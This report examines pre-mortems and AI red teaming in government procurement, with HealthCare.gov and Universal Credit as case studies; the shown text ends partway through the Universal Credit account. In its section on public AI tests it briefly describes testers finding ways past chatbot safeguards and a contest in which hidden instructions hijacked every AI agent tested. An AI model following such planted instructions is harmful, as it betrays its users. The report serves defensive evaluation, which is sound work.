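# Pre-mortems and Red-Team Requirements in Government Technology Purchasing

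## Pre-mortems, red teams and the stages of a government purchase

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which a team assumes its plan has already failed and lists the reasons why. A red team is a group assigned to attack or challenge a plan or system as an opponent or sceptic would. Both are used for worst-case analysis, which is any structured attempt to find the most damaging ways a system could fail. They matter to governments because public bodies now use software to decide who gets a benefit, count votes and guide weapons, and a mistake in such software recurs in case after case until somebody notices.

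Governments buy much of this software from companies. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) cites a US senator's 2023 statement that over half of federal agencies' AI tools came from commercial vendors, and reports that five of the seven cities studied could not build AI themselves. The purchase is therefore a natural moment to ask how a system might fail. Public buying already involves approvals, competitions and tests, and a worst-case analysis could be added to any of them. But a rule can require the analysis without specifying who does it or whether a bad result can stop the project.

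### How a pre-mortem works

The American psychologist Gary Klein gave the pre-mortem its best-known form. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he argued that people hold back their doubts during planning. In a pre-mortem, participants therefore imagine that the project has failed and explain what went wrong, instead of listing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary critique. This lets them raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

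A pre-mortem starts once the team has heard the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, each person works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic. The leader then goes round the room, beginning with the project manager, and each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

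One of Klein's examples is close to a government purchase. A team was preparing to supply new algorithms to military air-campaign planners, and one member had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting. In the pre-mortem, he pointed out that one algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so users who needed quick results would wait hours for them. The developers had already written a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project went very well. The example shows the kind of silence a pre-mortem is meant to break, but it is an anecdote from the method's inventor and does not show how often a session turns up anything so useful.

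The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) sets out a more laborious version of the pre-mortem, in seven steps. Suppose a city housing department plans to buy software that ranks applicants for social housing. The analysts assume the project has failed (step one) and define the failure as a court order to redo two years of allocations (step two). They list the immediate causes (step three), one of which is that the software ranked disabled applicants too low. They then work backwards from that cause (step four). The vendor trained the software on old allocations, from years when the city had few accessible flats. The department accepted that software because its tender included no questions about training data. The analysts stop there (step five) because the department controls the tender, and a decision within its control counts as a root cause. They repeat the process for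 the other causes (step six) and decide what to change (step seven).

How a team defines failure in step two strongly affects which risks it looks for. The Ministry's example of failure is a project that a higher authority cancels. A team that adopts this definition will look for threats to the project, and will consider harm to applicants only if somebody counts that harm as failure.

The sources also differ on who takes part. The Ministry lists the exercise among the techniques for a separate red team, whereas in Klein's version the project team does the exercise itself and its own manager receives the list. *How to run peer-assisted project pre-mortems*, from the Association for Project Management (APM), a professional body, describes team-only workshops as generally introspective, because the participants may still be in the project's honeymoon phase. It recommends bringing in peers from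 outside. Klein's procedure also has no step for cancelling the project, so it ends with a better plan even when the right decision was to drop the plan.

### Two meanings of "red team"

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop simulation called *Kriegsspiel* in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The term now covers two quite different activities.

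The first is challenging a plan. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a red team as a team that subjects an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge. It recommends about six people, including subject experts and intelligent people who are new to the subject.

The second is attacking a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines a *red team* as people with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's defences. AI red teaming, which descends from this second activity, means testing an AI model or product by trying to make it behave in harmful, insecure or wrong ways. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes structured testing for flaws, often with the developers' cooperation.

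For a buyer, challenging a plan and attacking a system differ mostly in timing. A department can challenge a plan before it has spent anything, but it has usually signed a contract by the time there is a system to attack. The two activities also find different problems. Reviewers of the housing plan can ask whether software should rank applicants at all. A team attacking the finished product can invent a thousand applicants and see which of them it treats badly, but the team will not normally have been hired to ask whether the city needs the product.

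Majumdar and colleagues think the AI field still tests systems that are already built but has largely lost the early critical analysis that red teaming was for. They would hold pre-mortems before development begins and then continue red teaming through seven stages, from inception to retirement. They offer an argument and a framework but do not test whether this broader exercise catches more problems. The ambiguity they complain of in the term also matters to anyone drafting a rule. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that without a common definition a red-teaming requirement is wide open to interpretation. A vendor could plausibly satisfy a loosely worded requirement by spending an afternoon trying hostile prompts.

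### What each stage of a purchase leaves open

A sizeable purchase begins with a **business case**, which sets out the department's need and compares ways of meeting it. The analysts cannot yet test a product, but their worst-case analysis can still change any part of the plan. For example, the housing department could keep ranking people by waiting time or hire two more caseworkers instead of buying a system. Majumdar and colleagues would have the team write down what the system must never do as well as what it should do, since this often brings out unspoken assumptions.

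The next stage is the **tender**, the invitation to companies to bid. If the pre-mortem found that training data could make the project fail, the tender must require bidders to disclose their data, report error rates for disabled applicants and let outsiders test the software. These demands belong in the tender because a department that adds a serious new one after the bids arrive may have to run the competition again. The UK government holds a review just before the tender. Under *Gate 2 Review*, guidance that the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) updated in August 2026, reviewers normally examine a project's delivery strategy before it makes any commitment to prospective suppliers.

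The **award** of the contract determines what anyone will be allowed to inspect later. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), written by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari for the Federation of American Scientists, analyses more than a thousand AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as covering transparency and 2.4% as covering fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more. If the housing department signs such a contract without a right to inspect the software, a later red team will need the vendor's permission to do its work.

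**Acceptance testing** is the buyer's check of the delivered product, and for most purchases it is a red team's first chance to attack that product. Testers can still get defects fixed, and the department can withhold payment if the contract allows it. But this is a late stage to discover that the software predicts the wrong thing, because the department has already spent much of the budget and a minister may have announced a launch date.

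At **launch**, the remaining choices concern scale and speed, such as how many people the system reaches first and whether staff can fall back on the old method. *Pre-mortems* (2018), a blog post from a UK government digital health team, describes a session held just before a private beta, a trial with a limited group of users. That is late to change the design but early enough to protect most of the public. After a full launch, analysis can limit the harm but no longer prevent all of it.

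**Later changes** are easy to forget. A vendor may update its model, or a department may renew an old contract for ordinary software that now includes AI features. Kim and Kesari also describe such renewals as a way AI enters government. The original review then no longer matches the system in use, and nobody has to repeat it unless a rule or the contract requires a new review after such a change.

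Some purchases skip most of this process. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in their seven cities and found that cost thresholds let staff acquire cheap or free AI without the usual purchasing checks. The sample is small and leans towards large cities, but a cost threshold would have the same effect in any city that uses one. These thresholds protect public money, so they can miss a free tool that affects residents in other ways, such as one that drafts refusal letters to housing applicants.

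### When a purchase makes policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that machine-learning systems often contain policy decisions, rather than only carrying out those that officials have already made. This makes weak review more than a financial problem. Somebody has to choose what the system predicts, which data it learns from, and whether wrongly flagging a person is worse than wrongly missing one. In the housing example, the vendor made housing policy by choosing to train the system on past allocations.

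Mulligan and Bamberger's main case is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the likelihood of future offending and that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged it, partly over its use of gender. In 2017 the US Solicitor General advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case, on the ground that it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Wisconsin said that the program compared each offender with others of the same gender. The state's supreme court prohibits gender as a factor in sentencing, yet Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the government had ever deliberated about using gender when it bought or used the program, and as far as they could tell, the vendor made that decision.

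This seems to be common. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. One jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply its algorithm and details of how it was developed.

Purchasing law does little to correct this because legislators designed it around price, fair bidding and competition. Generally, only a losing bidder has standing to challenge an award, so the housing applicant cannot challenge it. For some purchases, Mulligan and Bamberger would instead apply administrative law, which in the United States requires agencies to give reasons for their policies and often to consult the public. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* explains that their choice of purchases depends on two questions courts already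 ask: whether the decision limits the agency's future discretion and whether it has legal consequences. Administrative law would probably apply to software that ranks housing applicants but probably not to an internal scheduling tool.

One proposed remedy is the impact assessment, a written account of whom a system could harm and how, completed before an agency uses it. The agency would have to identify and explain its choices in public, but it could still buy the system after publishing an alarming assessment.

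### Official guidance on pre-mortems

Several governments recommend pre-mortems or something like them. A binding rule that names the method is hard to find.

The UK Ministry of Defence offers its handbook as a practical guide for civilian departments as well as the armed forces. The Behavioural Insights Team's *An Exploration of Potential Behavioural Biases in Project Delivery* (2017), a study for the Department for Transport, lists the pre-mortem first among its proposed solutions. In the United States, the strongest endorsement comes from contractors. The Energy Facility Contractors Group's *The Use of Premortem Techniques in Risk Identification* (2017) presents the method as a best practice after almost eight years of use. The group's risk managers, who were judging their own practice, concluded that the method identifies risks far more efficiently than other techniques and takes a team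 half a day. Other organisations have no duty to adopt it.

Canada and Australia have related material. The Canadian Digital Service's *De-risking government IT projects* supplies sample questions for officials whose role is to challenge IT projects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on the Management of Projects and Programmes* (2025) has more force and sets out the authorities that departments need from the Treasury Board. In Australia, the New South Wales Government's *Assessing risk in ICT/digital sourcing guidelines* recommend that the state's agencies assess risks, including those to the general public, from planning through to contract management.

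The UK's gate reviews are a more formal check. In the strict sense, a gate is a point where a project may not continue or receive money until someone outside the project team approves it. These reviews don't have that power. The *Review Team Briefing Note*, a 2021 document for reviewers, says the team leader can recommend stopping a project but has no authority to stop it. The real gate comes when the department's investment committee and the Treasury decide whether to approve the business case, informed by the reviewers' findings. NISTA also frames the review around time, cost, benefits and quality. A housing system could do well on time, cost and the benefits listed in its business case while treating disabled applicants unfairly.

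### Five questions, and a sum

Welfare software, voting machines and missiles have little in common as technology. The reviews that governments apply to them can be compared all the same, by asking five things:

1. What triggers the analysis? It may be a law, a price threshold, a risk rating or one manager's good sense.
2. How independent are its authors of the project team and the vendor?
3. What may they examine: the plan, the paperwork, or the working system with its code and data?
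4. Who receives the findings?
5. Does anyone have stopping power, meaning the authority to halt, delay or cut the funding of a project because of what the review found?

Klein's pre-mortem is a weak check in nearly every respect. The team leader decides whether to hold one, the team examines its own plan, and the findings go to the project manager, who may ignore them. A UK gate review is more independent, and for the largest projects its findings reach the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, but the reviewers cannot stop a project themselves.

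The last two questions matter because a review prevents a harm only if the reviewers find the flaw, the finding reaches a decision-maker, and the decision-maker acts on it. In a hypothetical case, reviewers find the flaw 80% of the time, half of their findings reach a decision-maker, and the decision-maker acts on a quarter of those. The chance that the review prevents the harm is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10, or one in ten.

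If the government hired reviewers who never missed a flaw, the result would rise only to 1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If it kept the original reviewers and doubled the chance of action instead, the result would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. Getting every finding to a decision-maker would also give 0.20. Better detection helps little in this example because detection was already good. If reviewers found only one flaw in ten, detection would be the obvious place to spend money.

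In real reviews, the three chances affect one another. A decision-maker will find it harder to dismiss a working attack than a line in a risk register, so better testing can also make action more likely. But reviewers who can stop a project may find fewer problems, because a project team that knows this has a reason to show them less.

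## How well pre-mortems and AI red teaming find problems

That calculation assumed an 80% chance of finding a flaw. To measure the chance, researchers would need to know both how many serious flaws a plan contained and how many the reviewers found, and they rarely know the first number. In most experiments on pre-mortems, researchers instead count the reasons people give or ask how confident they feel. Organisers of AI red-team exercises tend to announce the total number of findings, but a large total can come from skilled testers or from a bad system.

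### The 30% claim

Supporters of the pre-mortem often say that it makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for an outcome. The figure comes from an experiment on how people explain events, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They varied whether people treated an event as certain or only possible, and whether it was in the past or the future. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter reviewing research on the method, people who imagined that an event had definitely occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

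In 2007, Klein described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they treat the event as a fact, but the experiment does not support the word "correctly".

Suppose the team buying software to rank housing applicants can list ten reasons for failure in an ordinary discussion, and four of them are real weaknesses in the plan. The experiment suggests that the team would list thirteen reasons in a pre-mortem, but not that it would find 30% more real weaknesses, which would raise the four to about five. The three new reasons might include a serious gap in the tender, or they might all be far-fetched.

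A longer list can still be useful, because a team can only discuss risks that someone mentions, and it can dismiss a far-fetched one in a minute. The experiment also supports Klein's rule of treating the failure as certain, since certainty went with the extra reasons. An organisation could easily lose that rule when it turns the exercise into a form, for example by using a template to ask officials what might go wrong.

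### Confidence in the plan

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the pre-mortem itself in 2010. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and compared five conditions for evaluating it. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

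A loss of confidence is useful only if people were overconfident, and a drop in a rating does not show whether the students' doubts were right. The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the students may have improved the plan or may just have felt better after writing down some remedies. Officials who hold a pre-mortem could likewise feel reassured just because they added a few mitigations to the risk register.

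Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with a more everyday case. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university that gave them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second trial, with 43 students, the researchers found no significant difference between groups and people working alone. That trial was too small to rule out a modest difference, so it only weakly supports letting officials do the exercise alone.

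*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) describes much larger tests. In three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly. The others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. Imagining failure again reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led people to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how much participants then did to improve their results, such as more research.

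These were individuals thinking about their own bets and goals, so the effect may be weaker in a team, where a colleague can object. Still, a government project team can find plenty of outside causes to blame. A housing team that imagines "the vendor let us down" may never ask why it left training data out of its own tender. The UK Ministry of Defence's longer version of the exercise partly addresses this by having analysts work backwards until they reach a decision that the department controls.

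### Risks in a torpedo upgrade

In 2016, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published the experiment that most closely resembles a government purchase. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, divided them at random into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the pre-mortem or brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off a torpedo near its target, to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, which works on impact.

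A panel of senior academics judged the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk had to score above 70 for both creativity and plausibility to count as good. The researchers had based the scenario on a historical case, so the panel could also check whether the teams had anticipated the "black swans", the damaging surprises that people missed at the time. *The premortem* reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more good risks, proposed better changes to the plan and were better at spotting the black swans.

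This is better evidence than a change in confidence, because judges assessed the quality of the risks and some could be checked against what actually happened. But it comes from one fairly small experiment. Dividing 101 people into teams of four to six makes between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique, so a couple of unusually good teams could have affected the result. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the pre-mortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it was not superior in all of them. Brainstorming is also only one alternative, and a department deciding whether to require pre-mortems would want to know how they compare with hiring an engineer who has fitted such fuses before.

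### From a list of reasons to a changed plan

Teams do not always act on the risks they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports on ten teams, with 68 members in all, that held pre-mortems early in a year-long project to make a game. On average, a team produced 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to address them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines. Yet few of the teams scaled back their designs, even though the people in the meetings could have done so. A department that has already promised a minister a long list of features may find it even harder to cut any.

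People who use pre-mortems in government work are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, the American energy contractors' group, based its favourable verdict on a review of 39 real pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear complex. In an Atlantic Council article, Miller recalls leading an outside red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. Miller reports that over a couple of dozen reviews, the team and its sponsors always learned something new from a pre-mortem. These accounts at least concern real plans, but "something new" could be minor, and people are likely to think well of a method they have chosen to use for years. Miller also warns that people within government may use the results inappropriately. Officials who fear this have a reason not to mention their most serious concerns.

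None of these studies compared real projects that held a pre-mortem with similar projects that did not, so they cannot show whether pre-mortems improve project results. Such a trial would be hard to run because it would need many projects to detect even a worthwhile improvement. If pre-mortems would reduce the failure rate of a government's software projects from 50% to 40%, a standard statistical calculation shows that researchers would need nearly 400 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

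The lack of such a trial is therefore a weak argument against pre-mortems. A pre-mortem takes a team about half a day, which seems reasonable on the present evidence. But that evidence is much too limited to justify a rule that lets a department hold a pre-mortem instead of testing the system.

### Public tests of AI systems

AI red teamers test a working system, so they can demonstrate a problem instead of predicting it. In 2024 NIST and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, invited the American public to try red teaming (Axios, *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI*, 2024). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise from the organisers' side. In the online round, 457 adults enrolled to try to get harmful advice from an AI meal planner, false information from an AI travel guide and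 plot spoilers from an AI television guide. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information that a chatbot ought to withhold.

The second round took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers drew the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the first round and split them into two teams. Four companies had volunteered products for testing, including software that answers questions about documents and software that generates video. The teams looked for failures in six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's risk framework for generative AI was useful as a guide to testing.

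The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, says that around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards in two days. They also found some of NIST's categories too vague to be useful. Not all of the successful testers were engineers. *Red Teaming 2*, a blog post by a participant with a doctorate in the humanities, remarks that developers now have to worry about such people breaking their models. This is a reason to recruit testers from many backgrounds, at least for products that anyone can use by typing ordinary sentences.

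In a later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), the same participant confirms that the testers' report on the vulnerabilities was never released. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. Company representatives attended the event, so vendors could learn about the flaws directly, but a city considering one of the products could not.

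The US defence department planned to make more use of the results from its own exercise, which Humane Intelligence also ran. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models for two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot (DefenseScoop, 2025). Officials counted over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". The headline of CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) omits the word "potential", which matters because a finding might be an error that could kill a patient or a phrase that one doctor disliked. Many findings might also have the same cause.

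The timing was good because the department was still only considering the uses it tested. It expected the findings to shape its policies and to become benchmark datasets, meaning fixed sets of test questions, for evaluating future vendors and tools. That could improve many later purchases, but it does not settle whether military doctors should use any of the three models. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions a similar, earlier exercise by the department in spring 2024 that offered testers a financial bounty.

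Singapore's government made similar use of a late-2024 exercise on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues say it supplied useful data for new benchmarks. They argue that such public exercises produce meaningful results and that most countries could run them. But they do not count the findings from any of the exercises, and several of the authors work for Humane Intelligence, which helped run every one.

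### What it means to find nothing

A red-team report with no serious findings does not prove to a buyer that a system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to identify a risk does not show that the risk is low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

Suppose the software that ranks housing applicants makes a serious error for one applicant in every thousand. Testers who try it on 500 randomly invented applicants have about a 61% chance (0.999<sup>500</sup>) of seeing no error. They could then honestly report no findings, even though the software would make serious errors for about 100 people in a city with 100,000 applicants.

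The best reply to the warning is that good red teamers do not test at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* itself says a key advantage of red teaming is that testers can adapt to the particular system and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every product. Suppose all the errors in the housing software affect disabled applicants, who make up 5% of applicants. One disabled applicant in fifty then suffers an error. If the testers suspect this and run 500 invented disabled applicants through the software, their chance of seeing no error falls to 0.98<sup>500</sup>, or about one in 24,000.

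But somebody has to suspect the problem first, so it matters who is in the team and what instructions they receive. The report warns that results depend on both, as well as on the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model. A team of security specialists told to look for data leaks might never make up a disabled applicant to test the system with. Kennedy and colleagues say that red teams inside AI companies are often insufficiently diverse and favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users would choose. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, also asks who should define problematic behaviour. A government department buying a system can settle this in the contract, and it could first ask housing applicants what they are afraid of.

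NIST's pilot is one of the few that used both a red team and fixed tests on the same products. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that NIST examined seven applications from five organisations. It put a few set questions to each application, had red teamers attack it, and had ordinary users try it under realistic conditions. NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three of the applications, shown below. Expert annotators assigned the scores after reading the conversations. Scores run up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. Each row covers a different product and task, so only scores within a row are comparable.

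| Application | Set questions | Red team | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The travel guide looks almost harmless on the set questions, but its score is nearly five times as high with the red team, as defenders of red teaming would predict. The meal planner, however, scores much worse on its set questions than with the red team. Those questions were eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, some involving allergies or other dietary needs. The exact ratios mean little, because the annotators answered slightly different questions for each kind of test and these are examples from a small pilot. They do suggest that a buyer should pay for both kinds of test, since a red team can miss faults that ordinary requests reveal.

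It can be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. In 111 of 741 assessments across all three kinds of test, or 15%, the annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. Housing decisions would probably be harder to judge than recipes, because a tester would need to know how the city should have ranked each applicant.

Testers with enough time may be able to break every system. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as handling email. The contestants hid instructions in material that the agents read, and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models.

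A rule that an AI product must withstand red teaming would therefore have excluded every model in the contest. The results were still useful to buyers because they showed that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that the more capable ones were not always safer. CAISI also found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A department comparing bids could therefore collect attacks that defeat the strongest product and try them on the others, since attacks that defeat a weak product would reveal much less about a strong one.

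Red teamers also rarely measure how people would manage without the AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises that end once a model produces something harmful, without checking what a malicious person could have done with an ordinary web search. Public services need a similar comparison. For example, the 800 findings about military medicine would be easier to interpret beside a count of the errors that tired doctors make when they summarise their own notes. Without that comparison, a department doesn't know whether the software makes more mistakes than its staff, and could make the wrong decision about buying it.

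### What happens after the test

Red teaming is supposed to lead to repairs, but *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that plans for following up on the results were often vague or missing. It also found no consensus on the scope of red teaming, its structure or how to assess it, and argues that red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater". Majumdar and colleagues would require an organisation to record each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They do not think it must address every risk its red team identifies, but they regard the exercise as a performance if nobody has to respond to the findings at all.

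OpenAI, which has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, also acknowledges in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that findings go out of date. A vendor's report on last year's model may describe a product that the department can no longer buy. OpenAI also notes that red teaming is expensive for smaller organisations, which is a problem for any rule requiring a small town to commission its own.

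Benchmarks made from earlier findings, like those the defence department planned, are cheaper because a buyer can reuse them on every bid. But they cannot adapt as a red team can. CAISI observes that models are becoming more robust to known, fixed attacks while real attackers keep looking for new ones. If the defence department uses the same questions for several years, vendors will have time to prepare for them, and a rising score may then be weak evidence of how a medical chatbot would respond to a patient with an unusual complaint. The department would have to pay for some new attacks in each competition to find that out.

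## HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit: two reviews before launch

Good testing achieves little if the results never reach anyone who can act on them. Two large projects of the early 2010s had this problem: HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, and Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Reviewers found serious faults in both well before launch. The agency in charge of HealthCare.gov opened it on the promised day anyway, and it began to fail within two hours. The British government halted Universal Credit eight months before the national launch, after more than a year of similar findings.

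### Eighteen warnings about HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided for an insurance marketplace in every state, and the federal government had to run one wherever a state did not. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the work to one of its agencies, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which hired CGI Federal to build the main part of HealthCare.gov.

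The HHS Office of Inspector General later interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors to find out what had gone wrong. It counted 18 detailed, documented warnings that CMS received between July 2011 and July 2013, all sent formally to senior leaders or project managers.

Eleven reports came from TurningPoint Global Solutions, a firm that CMS had hired to assess progress. In February 2013 TurningPoint found many defects in the code, and in April its list of the ten biggest risks included inadequate planning for the site's capacity. A technical adviser had written six reports for the head of CMS and other leaders in 2012. In early 2013 the health secretary hired the consultancy McKinsey to review how CMS was managing the project. McKinsey's recommendations included putting one person in charge, which the federal government's chief information officer had already advised.

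TurningPoint's reports went only to technical staff, such as CMS's deputy chief information officer, the project's chief technician. Only senior officials, such as the CMS administrator, received McKinsey's findings, and the deputy told the inspectors that technical staff did not know about them. The administrator had received the adviser's reports in 2012, but the people with the best current evidence about the code could not move the launch date.

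CMS acted on some of the advice, but weakly. It put its chief operating officer in charge of the marketplace, but that official also kept the old job, and CMS never formally announced the appointment. Staff later said that "the group sort of knew" about it. An adviser also recommended a systems integrator to make sure the separately built parts worked together, but CMS's technical leaders thought the agency was already doing this.

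The inspectors found that as the project got worse, negative reports became so common that they no longer alarmed anyone. Technical staff began to avoid reporting bad news, partly because they still expected to succeed and partly because answering executives' questions took time away from the work. CGI Federal had noted in its weekly reports since February 2012 that CMS's late decisions were causing delays, but its managers never went outside the usual chain of command to tell the administrator directly.

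The project's problems finally got people's attention in July 2013, less than three months before the launch, when CGI Federal was late in delivering a fairly simple component for creating accounts and CMS found 105 defects in it. One official called this "our first inkling into how bad things were", although TurningPoint had been submitting scathing reports since the previous year. CMS began to cut features, and in August it increased its project staff from 51 to 111.

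By August, CMS and its contractors knew they could not finish testing in time, but CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay. Some staff wrongly believed that the law required the site to open on 1 October, when it only required insurance cover to begin by 1 January 2014. Others feared that a late launch would encourage Congress to repeal the whole law. CGI Federal did not ask for more time because the White House had publicly committed to the date. Yet CMS had postponed a launch before, when it opened the website for Medicare Part D, another of its large programmes, three weeks late.

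Federal guidelines also required a senior official to sign an "authorization to operate", which accepts the security risks of a new system. On 24 September CMS's chief information security officer objected that the main part of the site had not had enough security testing. The chief information officer normally signed these documents, but three days later the administrator signed this one. The authorisation lasted six months and required CMS to complete the tests after launch. The rule made somebody take responsibility for the risk, but it was not a gate in the strict sense, because the administrator headed the agency that had promised to launch.

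### A failed launch and a quick repair

About 250,000 people were using HealthCare.gov at the same time on 1 October 2013, five times as many as CMS had expected. Six people managed to choose an insurance plan that day. Heavy traffic was only part of the problem, as the inspectors heard that the software sometimes made over 100 database requests for an operation that should have needed one or two.

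Within three weeks the government had appointed new leaders and recruited engineers from technology companies. CMS moved the work to a single command centre and hired one of its existing contractors, QSSI, as systems integrator. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% by the end of the month. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December. But the website for small businesses opened a year late, and in February 2014 the system still could not resolve about 2.6 million mismatches between applicants' details and official records.

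Before the launch, advisers had recommended a clear leader and a systems integrator, two of the main repairs, so it is hard to argue that the warnings were too vague to use. The reviewers had found the flaws, and the failure came in the later steps of the chain of chances set out earlier.

Delaying the launch by two months, to 1 December, would still have left people two weeks to sign up for cover from January, but it might not have been enough time to fix the website. The repair may have been quick only because the failure was so public. The engineers who set aside other commitments to work on it might not have done so for a website that was merely late.

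### A starting gate after the start

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions planned to merge six benefits into one payment, Universal Credit. It promised to take new claims from unemployed people nationally from October 2013 and to finish moving everyone across by October 2017. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *Universal Credit* (2013) that the department's usual methods would have led to a launch in April 2015, and that the department could not explain how it had chosen October 2013. To save time, the department chose an "agile" approach, in which developers write software in small steps while officials are still working out the policy.

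The Cabinet Office and the Treasury launched the Major Projects Authority (MPA) in March 2011 to oversee projects like this. According to the National Audit Office's *Assurance for major projects* (2012), they did so because the previous checks had no coordinated design. The MPA's *MPA Starting Gate guidance for Depts September 2011* (2011) records that the prime minister had required departments to have a "starting gate" review before they began delivering a project.

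Universal Credit seems to have had a starting gate review in March 2011. Collins (2011), in *Universal Credit internal report*, reproduces the text of a review dated 8 March. Computer Weekly's *Universal Credit deadline forced DWP to use "unproven" agile development* quotes the same review, and the National Audit Office also lists an MPA review in that month. Timmins (2026), in *From disaster to completion*, a history for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, writes that Universal Credit had no such review because the MPA was still getting going, but this seems to be a mistake.

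But the review came too late to serve its purpose. Collins cites a Treasury definition of a starting gate as a check, made before the government publicly commits to a policy, on whether the policy can be delivered. By March 2011 ministers had already published their plans and introduced a bill in Parliament, and the department had begun to design and build the system.

The reviewers also reported an "impressively strong start" and were highly confident that the department could deliver Universal Credit, though they noted that the timetable was tight and the agile approach was unproven on this scale. They recommended an exercise close to a pre-mortem, in which the department would assess itself against a list of common causes of project failure and look for "danger zones".

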